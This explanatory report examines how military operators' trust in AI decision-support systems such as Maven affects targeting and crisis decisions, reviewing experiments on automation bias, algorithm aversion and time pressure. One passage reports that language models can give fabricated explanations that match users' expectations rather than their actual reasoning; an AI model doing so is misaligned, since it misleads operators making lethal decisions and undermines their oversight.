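# How operators' trust in AI outputs affects military crisis decisions and coordination between allies

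## What does it mean to trust an AI output in a military crisis?

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers an identification, assessment or recommendation, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems to pick out vehicles in satellite images, summarise intelligence, match weapons to targets and draft plans. An output is anything the software gives its user, such as a label on an image, a score, a warning, a page of analysis or a proposed course of action. The operator is whoever decides what to do with that output, whether a console crew, an intelligence analyst or a commander.

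A military crisis is a period of hours or days in which governments see a serious risk of war, or of a much larger war, and have to act with less information than they want. During a crisis, an operator can believe a wrong AI output or dismiss a correct one. Either mistake can contribute to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict becomes more serious because of acts that nobody meant to worsen it. Real crises are rare and governments keep most of their records secret, so researchers rely on experiments and on crisis simulations, which are structured games in which people or AI models play the decision-makers in an invented crisis.

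The US military's main platform of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. NATO has bought a version too. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and probably about 80,000 a year later. The later figure is an extrapolation from Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October 2026.

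### From the sensor to the commander

Suppose a satellite takes an image of an area. A computer-vision model, trained on examples to recognise objects such as missile launchers and towed guns, scans the image. The user's screen shows a yellow box around each detection.

The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, by Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in that US Army corps, describes what happens next. The whole staff sees the detections at the same time. Image analysts accept or reject them, and their corrections are used to improve the model. The staff then checks each remaining detection against rules the commander approved beforehand, which set out which targets matter most, what standard a target has to meet and how to attack it. Detections that pass go into a queue called Target Workbench, and from there to the artillery's fire-control computer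 or, over a data link, to an aircraft. Maven can also rank the available weapons for a strike by time, distance and fuel.

Since late 2024 Maven has also had a language-model layer, which first ran on Anthropic's Claude. Accounts of its role differ. CSIS cites a former Maven technology chief who said that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as closer to an interface that connects the other modules and does not itself recommend targets. The disagreement matters because someone can check a yellow box against the picture behind it, but there is no such picture for an assessment of intent.

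People see less of the evidence behind an AI output at each stage of approval. The image analyst sees the image itself. The commander could in principle open the same image, but receives only an item on a list that other people have already vetted. The person who fires the weapon may see almost no evidence. In *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, a Palantir representative described to Rozouvan a strike in which the platform sends a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile.

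Commanders relied on staff summaries long before AI, and no commander could study every image, but the volume of decisions has grown. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Army leaders hope to reach a thousand targeting decisions an hour with a targeting cell of roughly twenty people. The cell would have to make one decision every 3.6 seconds. If the work were split evenly and no two people looked at the same target, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, had this kind of arrangement in mind when she told members of the US Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person who presses it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics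 warn*).

### Trust, reliance and calibration

People who talk about "trusting the AI" usually conflate trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, which is an act. The standard definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes it as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An operator relies on an AI output when they act on it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become acts only as far as circumstances allow.

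Whether operators rely on an AI tool depends on their circumstances as well as their trust in it. An operator who trusts a tool may have no time to switch it on. Operators may also follow a tool they distrust to save time or reduce their workload, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher trust scores followed the AI's advice more often, but the scores accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation. The participants were not soldiers in combat, and the figure will differ in other settings. Still, surveys of how much officers trust AI are weak evidence of what they will do with an output during a crisis.

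Calibrated trust matches how often the system is right on the task at hand, which can differ from how often it is right overall. Probasco found that soldiers helping to develop Maven noticed that one of its algorithms got worse when the weather changed. Someone who knew only the algorithm's average accuracy would have trusted it too much when it was doing badly and too little when it was doing well. Lee and See call the ability to tell such differences apart "resolution", and an operator can be well calibrated on average with very little resolution.

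Calibrated trust can mean intervening less. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn (2025) uses this example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* to dispute the assumption that a person at the controls always adds safety. But the launch is a narrow task that the computer has performed a great many times, and very little in a crisis resembles it.

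An operator whose trust in an AI is perfectly calibrated must still decide whether to act on its output. Suppose the AI labels a vehicle as a missile launcher. Suppose also that striking a real launcher does a certain amount of good, striking a civilian lorry by mistake does nine times as much harm, and waiting does no harm. The operator should then strike only if the label has more than a 90 percent chance of being right. If the harm is 99 times the good, the threshold rises to 99 percent. An operator who correctly puts the chance at 95 percent should therefore strike in the first case but not in the second, even though their trust in the AI is the same in both.

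### Right and wrong outputs, accepted and rejected

Researchers often refer to two opposite errors, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide it into errors of commission, in which the user follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output in favour of human judgment even where the machine is more reliable.

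| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator accepts it** | Correct reliance. In a January 2023 exercise XVIII Airborne Corps passed Maven detections of training equipment to an artillery brigade and a B-52 crew, who hit practice targets with live weapons. | Over-reliance. In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile crews shot down allied aircraft that their system had classed as enemy missiles. |
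| **The operator rejects it** | Under-reliance. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. | Correct rejection. An image analyst looks inside a yellow box marked as a missile launcher, sees a lorry and rejects the detection. |

The description of the Vincennes case follows Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which uses it to argue that aversion gets less attention than automation bias but can do as much harm.

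An operator has to decide whether to follow an AI output without knowing whether it is correct, so a single bad outcome doesn't prove automation bias or algorithm aversion. If a system is right 98 times in 100 and the operator can see nothing that contradicts it, following it is sensible, even though doing so will turn out wrong twice in 100 times. Automation bias shows up as a pattern across decisions, or as a failure to take in contrary evidence that was available.

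Errors of omission do not fit the table neatly, because there is no output to accept. They fit if a blank screen is treated as an implicit report that nothing is there, which the operator accepts by moving on. These errors are harder to catch than errors of commission, because no yellow box marks a missed launcher for anyone to question later.

An operator who accepts an AI's advice may have judged it on its merits or may already have held the same view. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and pointed out that a four-way count cannot separate these two cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to record the person's own answer before showing the machine's. Combat records seldom contain that first answer, which is one reason real incidents are so hard to interpret.

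### Outputs that nobody can check, and outputs that nobody can explain

Verification means checking an output against evidence that does not come from the same system. Interpretation means understanding how the system arrived at the output. Discussions of "black box" AI tend to merge the two, but either can be possible without the other.

The yellow box is hard to interpret because nobody can say exactly why the model labelled this patch of pixels "launcher", but it may be easy to verify by sending a drone. The reverse can be true of a simple alarm that sounds whenever an aircraft without a transponder signal flies towards a ship above a certain speed. Every sailor on board understands the rule, but if the ship's radar is the only sensor in range, nobody can verify what it reports about the aircraft before the aircraft arrives.

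Verification often fails because there is no time, and sometimes because there is no second source or the apparent second source is the same as the first. An analyst who looks at the image behind a detection checks the model's reading of it but learns nothing new about whether the object is a decoy. Two reports that draw on one database share its mistakes, as may have happened when US planners worked from an outdated record of a building in Minab, Iran, that had become a school. Combining systems might make this worse. The Pentagon's AI chief has said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The sensors are as separate as before, but an operator who sees everything on one map has to make an effort to remember which items are independent.

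Secrecy can also keep an operator from checking an output, because an assessment may rest on an intercept or an agent's report that the operator has no clearance to read. Other outputs can't be checked yet because they predict events that haven't happened. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) compare a forecast of an enemy's next move to the next toss of a fair coin, where more data will establish the odds but not how the coin will land. Rather than have a system announce a 90 percent chance of an uprising, they would have it show how often unrest followed certain indicators in the past, a figure an operator can at least check against the past cases.

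Interpretation fails mainly because of how the models work. A neural network computes a label from a very large number of learned weights, none of which corresponds to a reason. The military ethicist Joseph Chapa told the same congressional hearing that small changes in the input can produce a substantially different output, and investigators may struggle to reconstruct a recommendation afterward. Language models create a further problem because they generate fluent reasons for their answers, often without sources. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that these reasons can be fabrications that match the user's expectations and have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Such explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

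Adding explanations to an AI output can make it feel more interpretable while still giving the operator nothing to check it against, which can make the problem of verification worse. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviewed the experiments on explanations and found that they rarely led people to follow right advice and reject wrong advice, and that in many studies they made matters worse. The 2026 experiment with the trust scores is consistent with this: people who relied on the AI's explanations tended to trust it more, and people who went to the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. Distrust may have led people to check the evidence rather than resulted from checking it, since one participant gave distrust as the reason for checking. A commander with only a few minutes would probably benefit more from a second sensor than from a written explanation.

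### What a crisis changes

All of this applies to a hospital or a bank as well. A crisis is harder in ways that compound one another.

Deadlines in a crisis are short, and the adversary sets many of them. The earlier calculation assumed that waiting for the drone does no harm, but the launcher may fire or drive away in the meantime. An operator who skips the check is therefore not necessarily careless.

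Missing a real attack and responding to an imaginary one can each be catastrophic, so operators have no safe default when they doubt an AI output. Many military actions are also hard to reverse. Unlike a bank that blocks a payment by mistake, a military cannot undo a missile strike, and the other side will respond long before it hears an explanation.

Unlike a patient being scanned, an adversary tries to fool the system. It hides its most valuable weapons, sets out decoys and may study how the other side's software fails. This makes trust harder to calibrate, because last month's track record is a poor guide to a system that somebody has since learned to mislead. Even without deception, a track record is less reliable in a crisis. Models tend to fail when conditions differ from those in their training data, as forecasts of shopping and traffic did when the pandemic began in 2020, and forces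 on the brink of war do not behave as they do in peacetime. The events that matter most, such as preparations for a surprise attack, are so rare that the model has few examples to learn from and the operator has little practice.

Operators' own expectations also make it harder for them to judge an AI output. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that people look less closely at the reasoning behind a conclusion they already agree with. A commander who has spent two days expecting an attack will find it easy to accept an AI warning of one.

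Working with allies brings more operators and governments into the decision. Their forces and systems need to be able to work together (interoperability), and each government may impose national caveats, which limit what its own forces may do within the coalition. Maven can restrict data and adjust the screen according to a user's role and clearance, which allowed officers from NATO countries to join one of the XVIII Airborne Corps exercises in 2023. These restrictions also mean that two allied officers can look at the same target on the same map when only one of them can open the intelligence behind it.

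## Do military users rely on AI too much or too little?

Military operators have trusted automated systems both too much and too little. The Patriot crews of 2003 believed a system that was wrong, while the crew of the Vincennes rejected correct information from theirs. These incidents don't show which error is more common, because nobody counts the times an operator accepts or dismisses an output without consequence. Experiments can provide better evidence, and three recent ones gave people a military task with an AI adviser. In one, members of the public relied on the AI most when they knew a little about the technology. In another, West Point cadets were harder to mislead than civilians of the same age. In the most recent, Israeli military personnel trusted AI less than they trusted human analysts.

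The experiments so far give little support to the fear that soldiers will accept whatever a machine proposes. They also don't show that soldiers rely on AI too little, because the three experiments used the same terms for different measures, and none shows how often military users reject correct outputs.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest of the three studies. In 2022 two polling firms gave its aircraft-identification task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They practised on five images without a time limit and got feedback after each.

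Ten test rounds followed. Participants had ten seconds, or seven in some rounds, to look at a partly hidden aircraft and call it friendly or enemy. A supposed team member then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. In the first five rounds, a careful person could work out the answer from what was visible. The last five were harder, and the picture could hide one of the three features altogether.

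The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing and training, and whether the advice was right or wrong. In addition to these eight combinations, there was a ninth condition in which participants got no advice and no chance to revise their answers. Everyone committed to an answer before any advice was given, so a changed answer is a sign of the adviser's influence.

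On average, people changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The description of the adviser made little difference. Calling an AI well tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points, about half the effect of moving from easier to harder rounds. An adviser described as a well-tested human had the most influence. Among advisers described as still in training, the AI had more influence than the human, and Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer an algorithm to a human analyst when neither is fully trained.

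Participants' own skill mattered more. Those who got every practice image wrong changed their answers in response to AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score. Most participants had good reason to want help, since the average practice score was 2.65 out of 5 and random guessing would average 2.5.

### The knowledge curve

Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They scored each participant's "AI background" from 0 to 1, combining how much the person had heard and read about AI, whether they could program and had knowingly used AI applications, and how they did on two quiz questions. Participants with the lowest score changed their answer to follow AI advice in an estimated 20 percent of rounds. The estimate was 25 percent for those with a middling score and 16 percent for those with the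 highest.

The researchers compare this curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little think they understand it and rely on it too much, and experts know when to check it.

The rise in this curve is better established than the fall, because few participants had high scores. Three-quarters of them scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The 16 percent figure is for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.9, about the highest score anyone got, Horowitz and Kahn's equation gives roughly 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no AI background. The position of the peak is also uncertain, since the raw averages peak at a score of around 0.2, which was typical of the sample, but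 the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42.

The curve also describes reliance, which is not the same as bias. Half of the advice was wrong, so a person who changes answers less often follows less of both the good and the bad advice. Judging whether knowledgeable people relied on the AI appropriately requires knowing which advice they took. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence on this for participants who had done badly in practice. When those with little AI background changed their answer on an algorithm's advice, they improved it about half the time, no better than chance. Those with the most AI background improved it nearly 70 percent of the time. Knowing about AI may have helped them tell good advice from bad, or it may go along with something else that helped, such as being quicker to recognize shapes.

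### Cadets and civilians

West Point now teaches all its cadets the basics of AI, so they should do well if knowing about AI improves judgment. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets from the academy's compulsory international relations course and compared them with the 702 participants in the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
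|---|---|---|
| Practice images identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, in rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Changed to a wrong answer when the AI's advice was wrong (easier rounds, adjusted estimate) | 8% | 18% |
| Average AI background score (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Agree minus disagree that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −7 points | +27 points |

The paper gives two pairs of figures for how often people changed their answers. Its tables give 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, and the number of observations suggests that these figures cover every round in which a participant received advice. The text gives 6.5 percent for cadets and 11.6 percent for civilians without defining what those figures count. In both pairs, cadets changed their answers roughly 60 percent as often as civilians.

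The cadets responded almost identically to human and machine advisers, but they were more likely to follow an adviser described as well tested. On the measure used in the text, they changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the survey called the adviser well tested and in 4.6 percent when it did not. For civilians the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' results as a sign of calibrated trust, since the cadets gave weight to evidence about the adviser and ignored whether it was a person or a machine.

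Relying more on an adviser described as "well tested" is a sensible habit, but it did not help the cadets in this experiment. The researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so that adviser was no more accurate than the other.

Kahn and colleagues' comparison of errors is more informative. It covers the easier rounds, in which participants could have checked the AI's advice against the picture. When that advice was wrong, civilians switched to the wrong answer an estimated 18 percent of the time (plus or minus about three points) and cadets 8 percent (plus or minus about four). The cadet figure rests on only 20 decisions, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. It may understate the difference, because cadets were right more often to begin with and so had more chances to switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

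Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians were equally averse to algorithms, at 44 and 45 percent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. Their counts make this hard to accept. The comparison covers 516 cadet rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets would have had AI advice. That advice should have been right in about half of them, or 258 rounds, and the paper classes 229 rounds as aversion. If aversion means keeping a wrong answer after the AI gave the right one, the cadets must have started out wrong in nearly nine of every ten rounds in which the AI was right. Yet they had identified 77 percent of the practice images correctly.

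In most of the 229 rounds, the cadet had almost certainly already given the right answer and had no reason to change it when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment provides good evidence of how often people follow wrong advice, but little evidence of how often they refuse right advice.

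### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues tentatively suggest that the cadets were harder to mislead because of their education, but several other differences between the groups might also explain it. The civilians answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025, when students were familiar with chatbots and their mistakes. The civilians came from nine countries and 57 percent were women, while the cadets attended one American academy and 72 percent were men. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, so they needed less help.

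The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for sex, age, practice score, trust in AI and AI background. In that analysis, however, a person's AI background did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. This is some evidence against the idea that AI education protected the cadets, although the analysis tested for a linear effect and would have missed a curved relationship like the one in the larger survey. Other parts of military training may matter more, or West Point may admit people who are slow to abandon an answer they have thought through.

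The cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians and less likely to find it sinister, and their overall trust score was slightly higher (0.61 against 0.59). But they were also more likely to call AI dangerous, and on balance they doubted that it is more accurate than people. Liking a technology while doubting its accuracy may help people use it carefully. Anyone going by the trust score alone would have wrongly predicted that the cadets would follow the AI slightly more often than the civilians.

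The participants were student volunteers. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 236 took part in return for a small amount of course credit. Sergeants and mid-career officers may behave differently, and Kahn and colleagues recommend testing them next. The task also left out errors of omission, in which a person overlooks an aircraft because the AI didn't flag it. These errors were impossible because every round showed an aircraft and required an answer.

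### A replica of a real targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, comes closer to the work that officers do. Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech led the research. They built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In the basic comparison, according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assess intelligence from either an AI or human analysts about a target in a simulated decision.

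Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The article's abstract, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes the result as "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Shereshevsky adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but urges caution because this is a single study with clear limitations.

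Giving participants more information about the recommendation shrank the difference. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation, while Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information "eliminated the gap". Either way, much of the participants' reluctance seems to have come from having too little information to judge the recommendation, rather than from a fixed dislike of machines.

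The experiment compares reliance on AI with reliance on a human analyst, so its result doesn't show whether officers rely on AI too much or too little. That depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that only 60 of 100 proposed strikes are sound, and that officers approve 90 of them when an analyst makes the proposals and 80 when an AI does. By the experiment's measure these officers are averse to AI, yet they approve at least 20 unsound strikes that it proposes. Preferring the analyst isn't necessarily a mistake either, unless the AI is more reliable.

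Soldiers in the experiment approved fewer strikes when an AI recommended them than when a colleague did. If they regarded software as more objective than their colleagues, they should have approved more. The result counts against the view, which Shereshevsky notes is common among legal and ethical scholars, that decision-makers will defer to an AI's targeting recommendations until they do little more than rubber-stamp them.

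### What officers say they would trust

Surveys have reached more senior people than the experiments have, but they record what people say about AI, not what they do with its outputs. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare senior officers for strategic posts. In this conjoint survey, the officers judged a series of imaginary systems whose features varied at random, so that the researcher could work out how much each feature raised or lowered their trust without asking them directly.

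The officers trusted AI in strategic deliberations more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise and when people kept some control over it. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. Oversight, especially by international bodies, raised their trust. Lushenko argues that this contradicts earlier claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. He cites a study of senior British officers by Miron and colleagues (2025) that found largely similar considerations.

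These officers were far from enthusiastic about AI. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reported from his research that service members generally question the merits of partnering with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal power. He and the philosopher Robert Sparrow also surveyed cadets for *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), because researchers often assume that junior personnel will trust AI automatically. According to Kahn and colleagues, this line of research shows that military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how far anyone should use it and how closely people should oversee it.

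This only loosely fits the picture of a wary profession. An officer who reads a description of a system in a classroom faces no deadline or enemy, and a wrong answer has no consequences. Lushenko also points out that trust in AI can be partly a performance. Leaders set the tone in a unit, and subordinates adopt or shun a technology partly because of what others will think of them. The same officer might therefore express doubts at a war college, where doubt is respectable, but follow the system without question under a general who has staked their reputation on it.

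### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because the experiments measured different things. The cadet experiment mainly shows how often people take wrong advice, and the Israeli experiment shows whether they prefer a human source. A group of soldiers could resist wrong advice and also prefer human analysts, so these two findings are compatible. But both experiments also compared an AI with a human adviser, and their results conflict because the cadets treated the two alike while the Israeli personnel did not.

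#### Stakes

The obvious difference is that civilian lives were at stake in the Israeli scenarios, while the cadets faced no consequences for misidentifying a silhouette on a screen. Higher stakes can make people appear to dislike machines even when they don't. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts are right 97 percent of the time and the AI 93 percent. Both pass the 90 percent threshold from the earlier missile launcher example, in which a mistaken strike did nine times as much harm as a correct one did good. If more civilians live nearby and the harm is 19 times the good, the threshold rises to 95 percent. The officer would then accept only the analyst's recommendation, despite having the same opinion of the AI as before.

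On this reading, the question is whether the officer has estimated the AI's accuracy correctly. If the AI is right 98 percent of the time, the officer is rejecting good recommendations because of a slight underestimate. If it is right 93 percent of the time, as the officer believes, the officer is behaving well and "aversion" is misleading.

Older evidence on soldiers and drones also suggests that stakes matter. In 2017 Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported that soldiers trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when ground forces were under fire. The lives at risk were those of their own side. Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* notes that others have contested the finding. Telling excessive caution from justified caution would take an experiment that varies the stakes while controlling whether the AI's output is right, and no experiment has yet done this.

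#### The task and the training

The aircraft identification task had a right answer, which participants could find for themselves in the easier rounds. Approving a strike requires judging how many civilian deaths a target is worth, and people may be less willing to follow a machine on that than on identifying an aircraft. This would explain why the cadets didn't mind whether their adviser was an algorithm. It would also mean that neither result applies to every use of a system like Maven, whose users do both kinds of work. An image analyst who checks yellow boxes does work similar to the cadets' task, while the commander who approves the strike makes a decision more like that of the Israeli participants.

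Both the cadets and the Israeli personnel had military training, so training can't explain why they differed. What they had heard about AI might explain it. By the time of the Israeli research, people were arguing bitterly in public about AI targeting in Gaza, and a replica of a targeting system could have reminded participants of that argument. The cadets saw an algorithm that recognises aircraft, which had no such associations for them. Nationality may also matter.

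#### Blame

People try to avoid the kind of mistake they expect to be blamed for. An officer who approves a strike that kills a family is on record as having approved it. But if the same officer declines to strike and the surviving enemy attacks a month later, nobody may ever connect the attack with that decision. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research finding that people condemn harmful acts more than harmful failures to act, even when the results are the same. Officers who approve strikes therefore have a motive to reject doubtful AI outputs.

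The crew of an air-defence battery may have the opposite incentive, to act on a warning. If they ignore a warning of an incoming missile and it proves real, people on their own side die within minutes and the cause is plain. An operator whose opinion of AI never changed might therefore look averse to it in one job and biased towards it in the other.

Using AI can also change who is blamed for a mistake. Following its advice may give users an excuse, or it may increase the blame they receive. Lushenko expects that if a war failed after leaders had adopted a machine's recommendations, they could face anything from censure to removal from command. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) asked Americans how much they blame drone operators when a mistake kills civilians. But the reliance experiments did not vary who would be blamed for what, so blame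 is a plausible but untested explanation for how much users rely on AI. A simple test would warn half the participants that every wrong strike will be investigated, and the other half that every missed threat will be.

#### Behaviour under study and behaviour in war

Military users who know that researchers are watching them have a reason to look careful, and that alone could make them seem more sceptical of AI than they are. The best-known allegation about Israeli practice suggests heavy reliance on AI. CIGI's *AI at War* relays a report that officers often took less than 20 seconds to approve the suggestions of Lavender, a system that flagged suspected militants in Gaza. But Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of approvals in seconds are probably incorrect, and the Israeli military says that trained people make the decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision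 made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*.

Even if every participant behaved naturally, the experiments leave out much of what would make an operator complacent, most importantly familiarity with the system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The aircraft task lasted only ten rounds, and the advice was wrong in half the rounds that included it. Nobody has run the experiment on operators who have watched a system be right for six months, and their state of mind would be very different.

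Reliance on AI also depends on standing procedures. If these instruct a crew to treat an output as correct unless they can show otherwise, the crew will rely on it heavily whatever they privately think. Kahn and colleagues point out that the fault would then lie with the senior officers who wrote the procedure, not with operator bias. Experiments on individuals can't detect this effect because each participant is free to decide alone.

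The number of decisions matters too. To illustrate the difference in pace, Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI that produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90 percent of the human proposals and, being averse to AI, only half of the AI's, they would approve 90 human-proposed strikes and 9,125 AI-proposed ones. For the number of mistaken strikes to stay the same, the AI-proposed strikes would have to go wrong about a hundredth as often.

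## What does time pressure do to people who cannot check an output?

People with a deadline look at less evidence and give more weight to advice they have already seen. A mostly accurate AI can therefore help them most when time is short, but they are also more likely to accept its mistakes. Some hurried people stick with their own first answer instead of relying on the AI, and some fail to decide at all.

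### How a deadline changes behaviour

A deadline becomes time pressure only when it causes enough stress that people feel they have to cope with it, according to *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, a research protocol that summarises the older psychology. A trained radar crew might feel little pressure with two minutes to decide, but a cabinet would feel a great deal.

People cope with time pressure mainly by cutting short their search for information. In one experiment that the protocol cites, people under heavy time pressure used less information and relied more on information that pointed to bad consequences. An officer facing a missile warning might likewise dwell on what a real attack would do and overlook signs that the warning is false. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which hurried people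 looked at less information, and what they looked at tended to fit the framing of the choice as a gain or a loss. That experiment did not involve AI, but a label such as "hostile" also frames what an operator sees next.

An AI output lets people skip searching for an answer themselves. People who see an answer first tend to treat it as an anchor, a starting point they adjust from as they think. If they run out of time, they stop adjusting early and end up close to the anchor, whether or not it was good.

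### Experiments with a clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested this by asking people to use logical rules to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. An AI adviser recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a timer that allowed a minute for each patient, but they could run over.

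| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Score when the AI's advice came first | 77% | 74% |
| Score when people answered before seeing the advice | 79% | 76% |
| Followed wrong or inferior advice that came first | 41% | 59% |
| Followed wrong or inferior advice after giving their own answer | 36% | 44% |

When the timer was running, people who saw the advice first were less critical of the AI and followed far more of its bad recommendations. The AI was also more useful to them under the deadline, because the timer lowered their accuracy by only three points, compared with fifteen for people working alone. Answering before seeing the advice somewhat protected people from bad recommendations, but took about 14 seconds longer per patient.

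In the smaller experiment, people worked five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without a timer, and the researchers found no reliable increase in reliance on bad advice when the timer was on. People who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it was gone. If military crews behave the same way, crews that had to hurry during one alert could keep hurrying during the next, even when they have more time.

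Two older experiments used tasks closer to military work. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid. Time pressure made them depend on the aid more, which improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. According to a follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with enough time had tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and had done worse than the aid would have done alone. Time pressure can therefore correct under-reliance by accident. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System for Strike Planning*, people matching missiles to missions used the automation more often when time was short, but their overall strategies did not change significantly.

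Professional experience reduces the effect but does not remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. A ten-second countdown ran for half the images. Average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less.

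The experts switched from a correct judgment to the AI's wrong one as often with the countdown as without it, in 19 of 280 cases (about 7 percent) in both conditions. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Some of the reversals may also have had nothing to do with the AI, since an expert can judge the same image differently two weeks later.

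Time pressure does not always make people rely more on AI advice. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies, including those by Swaroop and Rosbach, as "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on external tools, but that is too strong for AI advice. One of the seven, by Swaroop and colleagues, describes work by Cao and others in which people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. Giving them less time to revise their answers usually made them rely on the AI less. In *Under Pressure*, a 2025 master's thesis from Utrecht University with 74 participants, time pressure made people less inclined to reject poor AI advice but did not make them use good advice more.

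Part of the disagreement probably comes from when the advice arrives. Accepting an AI label saves time for an operator who sees it before looking at the evidence, but an operator who has already reached a view saves time by keeping it. The aircraft experiment described earlier doesn't settle this, because Kahn and colleagues varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible.

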